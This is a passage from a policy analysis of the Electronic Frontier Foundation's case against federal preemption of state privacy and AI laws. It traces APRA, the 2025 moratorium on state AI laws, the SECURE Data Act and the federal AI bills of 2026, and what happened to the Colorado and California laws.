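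The groups' complaint about fines is less convincing. The April draft set a fine of $100 a day, up to $10,000 a year, and the May draft replaced it with civil penalties under the Federal Trade Commission Act. The groups saw this as a further weakening, because California charges $200 a day for failing to register and $200 for each failure to delete, with no annual limit. But federal civil penalties could then exceed $50,000 per violation, far more than either fixed amount. The groups argued more convincingly that case-by-case penalties are less predictable and take regulators more work to obtain.

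Their best argument was about where the deletion mechanism came from. Congress had rejected the idea several times before California adopted it in the Delete Act, and APRA's sponsors added their own version the following year. The groups argued that if ADPPA had passed in 2022, it would have prevented the California law. This sequence of events is good evidence for EFF's view that states try out protections that Congress later copies. Preemption also threatened the law Congress was copying, since APRA would have overridden the Delete Act before its deletion mechanism was due to start in 2026.

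### State officials and business groups

State officials shared EFF's main objection. On May 8, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 14 other attorneys general urged Congress not to preempt stronger state laws, arguing that states adapt better to new technology, according to LexBlog (2024).

California's privacy agency, which had a stake in the outcome as it did in 2022, formally opposed H.R. 8818 on June 26. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8818, The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), Ashkan Soltani added to the data broker comparison that a California broker that cannot verify a deletion request must still stop selling or sharing the person's data. Like EFF in April, he objected to gaps in APRA's list of sensitive data, and he added sexual orientation to the gaps EFF had identified.

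A coalition of business associations and technology groups, by contrast, told McMorris Rodgers that the bill failed to set a uniform national standard and that any serious federal privacy law had to preempt state law fully. The Software & Information Industry Association was pleased that the June draft dropped the AI provisions and allowed 60 days to cure violations, but still had "significant issues" with the bill (SIIA, 2024). The advertisers' lobby group, Privacy for America, was more hostile and declared its "strong opposition", according to Biometric Update's *Opposition to U.S. federal privacy law grows louder* (2024).

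Geoffrey Manne, of the International Center for Law and Economics, had told StateScoop that Congress could get around the dispute by letting each company choose which state's privacy law to follow, much as companies choose where to incorporate. Companies would then avoid a patchwork of state laws without Congress setting a federal ceiling. However, a company could choose the weakest law, so the proposal would not have met EFF's objection.

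### How the bill ended

The full House Energy and Commerce Committee planned to consider H.R. 8818 on June 27 but cancelled the session that day, reportedly with little notice. McMorris Rodgers repeated her support for the bill, according to Hunton's *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates* (2024). The committee never voted on it.

By then the bill was losing support on both sides. Republican leaders had reportedly opposed the earlier version, and Axios expected them to dislike the new one too because of its provisions on preemption and private lawsuits. Removing the AI and civil rights sections had angered groups that might otherwise have defended the bill. In a June 26 press release, the National Consumer Law Center (2024) called the new draft "worse than no bill", objecting to preemption and the loss of the civil rights protections. A coalition of civil rights and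 privacy groups asked the committee to postpone the session and restore the protections, according to Free Press' *Last-Minute Changes to New Privacy Bill Eliminate Essential Civil-Rights Safeguards*. American Action Forum's *Where Congress Stands on the American Privacy Rights Act* describes another obstacle, a disagreement over whether to include separate legislation on children's privacy.

Preemption was therefore one of several causes, and EFF's objection to it was probably not decisive. Republican leaders controlled what reached the House floor, and their reported concerns were AI regulation, private lawsuits and the terms of the preemption compromise. Business groups were pressing them for more preemption. The dispute over preemption still hurt the bill, because any change to satisfy one side would have lost votes on the other.

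In September, Pallone tried a different approach, an amendment that would have attached much of APRA to a children's privacy bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). The amendment's table of contents has no section on lawsuits by individuals, and its section on APRA's relation to other laws covers only federal ones. Pallone had apparently dropped both halves of the bargain, leaving state laws largely alone but giving individuals no right to sue. Congress did not pass that version either, and APRA expired when the session ended in January 2025.

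## 2025 and 2026: state AI laws and a new federal privacy bill

Four months after APRA expired, House Republicans tried to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence. EFF opposed this with the arguments it had made about privacy law, and it returned to that subject in 2026, when Republicans introduced a new federal privacy bill.

### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ban on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. The ban would bar states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years, according to ITPro's *A decade-long ban on AI laws is a "terrible idea"*.

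EFF came out against the ban that week. It referred readers to its earlier writing on privacy and said that "many of the same arguments apply here". It argued that the ban would override existing state laws and keep states from responding to new problems, and that Congress had been far slower than the states to deal with new technology. EFF added that AI had changed so much in three years that it was hard to imagine what the industry would look like in ten years.

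Unlike APRA, the ban would have displaced state law without putting federal rules in its place. The law firm DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) described federal control of AI as possible but not guaranteed. The ban would also have given nobody new rights, while APRA would at least have done so for people in states without a privacy law. However, several of the state laws at stake, including the Colorado AI Act, had not yet taken effect, so much of what people stood to lose was future protection.

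Supporters of the ban argued against a patchwork of state laws. ITPro cites an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, warning that a "patchwork of parochial regulatory policies" could hold back American AI at a critical time. State legislators and other critics replied in an open letter that many state laws versus one set of federal laws was a false choice, because Congress had passed almost no AI laws. This was a good argument against the ban, but it would not apply to a bill that set its own federal rules.

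The House passed the budget bill containing the moratorium by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, as Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. By then the drafters had exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, which also noted opposition from senators of both parties. On July 1 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

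### The defense bill and the executive order

Late in 2025, supporters tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. EFF wrote to Congress to oppose this and said it would have the same concerns about a standalone bill or an executive order. It also objected to "punitive measures" against states that had passed AI laws. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill.

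President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

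Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), responded that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He was right that an order cannot preempt state law by itself. The administration can still sue states and withhold money from them, and a state may change its law to avoid both.

In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that set out a related theory. The statement described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, meaning that the conflict would displace the state law even though Congress had written no preemption clause. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts, so a judge would have to accept the theory before it could displace a state law. As of late November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's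 theory had led to a court ruling that settled the question.

### Which AI laws EFF supports

EFF defended the power of states to pass AI laws, but said in a May 2025 post that it supported some AI bills and opposed others. It said many of them struggled to balance innovation and free speech against consumer protection and equal opportunity, and it called Colorado's law "far from perfect".

EFF opposes California's A.B. 412, which would make AI developers identify the copyrighted works they use for training. In *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, Mullin (2026) argued on EFF's behalf that no usable list of copyrighted works exists to check training data against. He expected large companies to hire lawyers and compliance staff, and independent developers and nonprofits to give up. Business groups make the same complaint about what state privacy laws cost small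 firms.

Mullin also wrote that copyright belongs at the federal level because creators and users benefit from "a single set of nationwide rules". The main argument for preempting state privacy law is similar. EFF can distinguish the two cases, since a detailed federal copyright statute already exists and federal courts were deciding how it applies to AI training, whereas Congress has never passed a comprehensive privacy law. But EFF still accepts national uniformity in some fields, so its objection to uniform privacy rules depends on how good the federal rules are likely to be and whether Congress would keep them current.

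On September 18, 2026, Tsukayama and three colleagues responded to California Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order on AI oversight. In *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026), they welcomed the order as a chance for public discussion. They were more immediately concerned about harms already occurring, such as biased automated decisions in employment, than about "sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence".

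That priority helps explain which state laws EFF wants to protect. In *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, Alajaji (2026) writes that Newsom signed two bills in 2026 that EFF counted as victories, one on automated decisions at work and one on workplace surveillance. The first, the No Robo Bosses Act, stops employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline someone. If an automated system was the main evaluator, a person must review the decision, and workers have a right to know about the system's role, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025, as Marr (2026) noted in *Punching In*.

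### The SECURE Data Act

On April 22, 2026, Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413). It came from a working group of House Republicans and had no Democratic support. Like APRA, it would let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of targeted advertising and data sales.

In May, EFF published a critique of the new bill by Mario Trujillo, who had also written its friendlier response to the first APRA draft. He called the bill "not a serious consumer privacy bill" and said it was weaker than most of the state laws it would replace.

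The SECURE Data Act would preempt any state law that "relates to" its provisions, a much broader test than APRA's "covered by". Trujillo wrote that this would end all 21 state consumer privacy laws and could also displace the data breach laws of all 50 states, because the bill deals with data security. APRA had expressly preserved state rules on breach notices.

His claim about the consumer privacy laws was well supported. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*, an analysis for the IAPP, also expected the bill to preempt those laws, along with state registries of data brokers, but thought it would only "possibly" reach some laws for particular sectors. In a 1995 case about employee benefits, the Supreme Court refused to read similar wording, "relate to", as broadly as the words allow, since almost anything can relate to anything else. Trujillo's estimate that the bill would wipe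 out "dozens, if not hundreds" of state protections is therefore plausible, but the higher figure depends on courts reading the clause broadly.

The clause could also affect lawsuits. At a House hearing on June 3, EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, described a case in which a Kentucky school district accused social media companies of harming students with addictive designs. The companies had just settled for $27 million. Fitzgerald said many of the district's claims involved personalized feeds and cited the companies' privacy policies, so defendants in similar cases could argue that the claims "relate to" the bill (*Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, 2026).

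Trujillo repeated EFF's view that federal privacy law should be a floor. He replaced the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which EFF had cited in 2022, with better examples, the federal laws on video rental records and electronic communications. Fitzgerald still listed the credit reporting law as a floor.

APRA would have let individuals sue over violations, with many limits, but the SECURE Data Act has no private right of action. Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce it, and they would first have to give a company 45 days to fix the violation. A company that did so would pay no penalty. APRA's cure period applied only to individuals seeking injunctions, while this one would apply to regulators and cover every violation.

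Fitzgerald's example was a Texas lawsuit that accused the insurer Allstate of secretly collecting and selling drivers' location data. Under the bill, a company in that position could stop within 45 days and owe nothing for what it had already done. She noted that many states had made their cure periods temporary or left them to the enforcer's discretion.

**Data minimization.** APRA would have limited data use to what a person had requested or to a list of permitted purposes. The SECURE Data Act would limit companies to data that is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclose. A company could therefore use more data by disclosing more purposes, which is why Trujillo called the rule data minimization "in name only". Connecticut has a similar rule, and Fitzgerald quoted the state's attorney general calling it an "exploitable standard".

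The bill is stricter than APRA's first draft in requiring consent before a company processes any sensitive data. The APRA draft generally required consent only for transfers. But Fitzgerald pointed out that the bill would let companies obtain this consent through general terms of service, which many states forbid.

The weather app from the 2024 example shows the combined effect. Suppose a user in Ohio accepts terms that say the app records her precise location around the clock to "improve our services". This tracking probably broke APRA's minimization rule, but it would probably be legal under the SECURE Data Act. If the company later ignored her request to delete the records, she could have sued under APRA. Under the SECURE Data Act, she could only complain to a regulator, and the company could avoid a penalty by deleting the records within 45 days of the regulator's notice.

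### The supporters' case

Supporters at the June hearing presented the bill as an extension of laws states had already passed. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said differing laws in 22 states confused businesses and left people elsewhere unprotected, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses were struggling with the differences and called the bill's model "proven", according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

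Bilirakis had a point about coverage, because people in the other 28 states would have gained rights to see and delete their data. In its critique, EFF did not weigh that gain against what people in the 22 states would lose. Fitzgerald went too far when she called the bill weaker than "the weakest state law". The bill matched the weakest states on two points. By her own count, ten of the 22 states did not require companies to honor browser signals that refuse tracking, and three did not require them to assess the risks of their data processing.

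The bill's drafters also pointed out that state privacy laws usually do not let individuals sue, as Zweifel-Keegan and Botero note. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, went further in its written comments, *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* (2026), and preferred the bill to APRA because it leaves out private lawsuits. It argued that such lawsuits raise costs and divert money from compliance, while expert agencies enforce the law more consistently. By contrast, Trujillo argued that regulators cannot catch every violation and that the Trump administration had "gutted" the federal agencies responsible for enforcement.

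The comparison with state laws is fair, but it does not justify displacing laws such as BIPA that do let people sue. The SECURE Data Act's preemption was broader than that of ADPPA and APRA, and it lacked the limited right to sue that they offered in return. EPIC had supported both earlier bills despite their preemption clauses because it thought their rules were mostly stronger than state law, but it considered this one "worse than no federal data privacy law at all". EFF, unlike EPIC, had also opposed APRA.

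Even some Republicans had doubts. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get people's consent before sharing their data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon said he often clicks "yes" without reading the terms.

Quinlan (2026) reported in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that by September, the IAPP's Cobun Zweifel-Keegan thought the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2026 was "vanishingly small". As of early December, Congress had not passed the bill, which will expire when the session ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control the House, so a new version would need some Democratic votes to pass there.

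### What happened to the state laws

EFF's case against preemption assumes that states respond to new technology faster than Congress and protect people better. Three of the state efforts at issue in 2024 have since tested that assumption.

The Colorado AI Act is the worst example for EFF. It was due to take effect in February 2026. According to EFF, several AI companies lobbied in 2025 to delay and weaken it, and the legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then challenged it in court. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

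The impact assessments that the ACLU's coalition had wanted to protect from APRA therefore never took effect. Colorado acted before Congress but did not keep the protections it passed. Federal pressure may have contributed, although the first delay came before the president's executive order. Colorado also showed that a state can quickly revise a law it considers unworkable, an advantage EFF usually mentions only when a state wants to strengthen its law.

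The California Delete Act has done much better. California opened its deletion tool to the public in January 2026, and the law required data brokers to start acting on requests in August. Congress has not passed its own version. The SECURE Data Act would create a national registry of data brokers, but Frank Pallone said at the June hearing that the bill would take one-step deletion away from Californians. This is good evidence for both parts of EFF's claim, though the tool helps only California residents.

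California voters told the state in 2020 to write rules on automated decisions, but its privacy agency did not finish them until September 2025. Companies have until January 2027 to comply with the main requirements. The rules will let people opt out of some automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit, and find out how a system was used in their case.

After objections from businesses and from Newsom, the agency narrowed the rules to systems that replace or nearly replace human judgment. A company can avoid the rules by having a person make the decision, but that person must understand the system's output and have the authority to change the result. California's rule is still stricter than the SECURE Data Act, which would let people opt out only of "solely automated" profiling. Trujillo warned that "the flimsiest human review" would be enough to get around that limited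 opt-out. California's rule is better than the federal bill's, but it took more than six years to bring into force.

Other states have kept strengthening their privacy laws. Fitzgerald listed Maryland, Oregon, Virginia and Connecticut as states that had banned the sale of at least some sensitive data. Twelve states require companies to honor browser signals that refuse tracking. California went further in 2025 with A.B. 566, an EFF-supported law that requires browsers to offer such a signal. The SECURE Data Act would instead give the Secretary of Commerce three years to report on whether the technology is feasible.

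But states take some of these ideas from elsewhere. Maryland has one of the country's stricter privacy rules, which limits companies to the data they need for a product or service the customer requested. Fitzgerald traced that rule to ADPPA, a federal bill that never became law. She also described how weaker ideas spread. Technology companies helped draft a model bill that failed in Washington State, and a lobbyist then encouraged a Virginia legislator to introduce a similar one. The Virginia bill became law in 2021, and many other states followed the same model.

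### Federal AI bills in December 2026

No federal statute broadly preempts state AI law, but members of Congress keep proposing one. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the recommendation would have let states keep enforcing general child protection laws.

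On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unlike the 2025 ban, it included federal rules. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to disclose information about those models and report serious safety incidents, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

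The time limit resembled the expiry clause Daniel Solove had suggested for ADPPA. It would have partly addressed EFF's concern about freezing the law, although three years is a long time in AI. The draft was also much narrower than the 2025 ban. Tsukayama and her colleagues consider state laws on how employers use AI to make decisions the most urgent kind, and such laws do not obviously target the development of models.

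In July the two sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the act still preempted state safeguards. The bill would bar new state requirements for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state rules for companies and people that use AI, along with generally applicable laws and protections for minors.

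*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that called for "floor preemption". EFF had asked for the same arrangement in privacy law since 2022, and it raises the same question of who decides which law is more protective. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that, as of December 4, none of the three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI would override stronger state laws.
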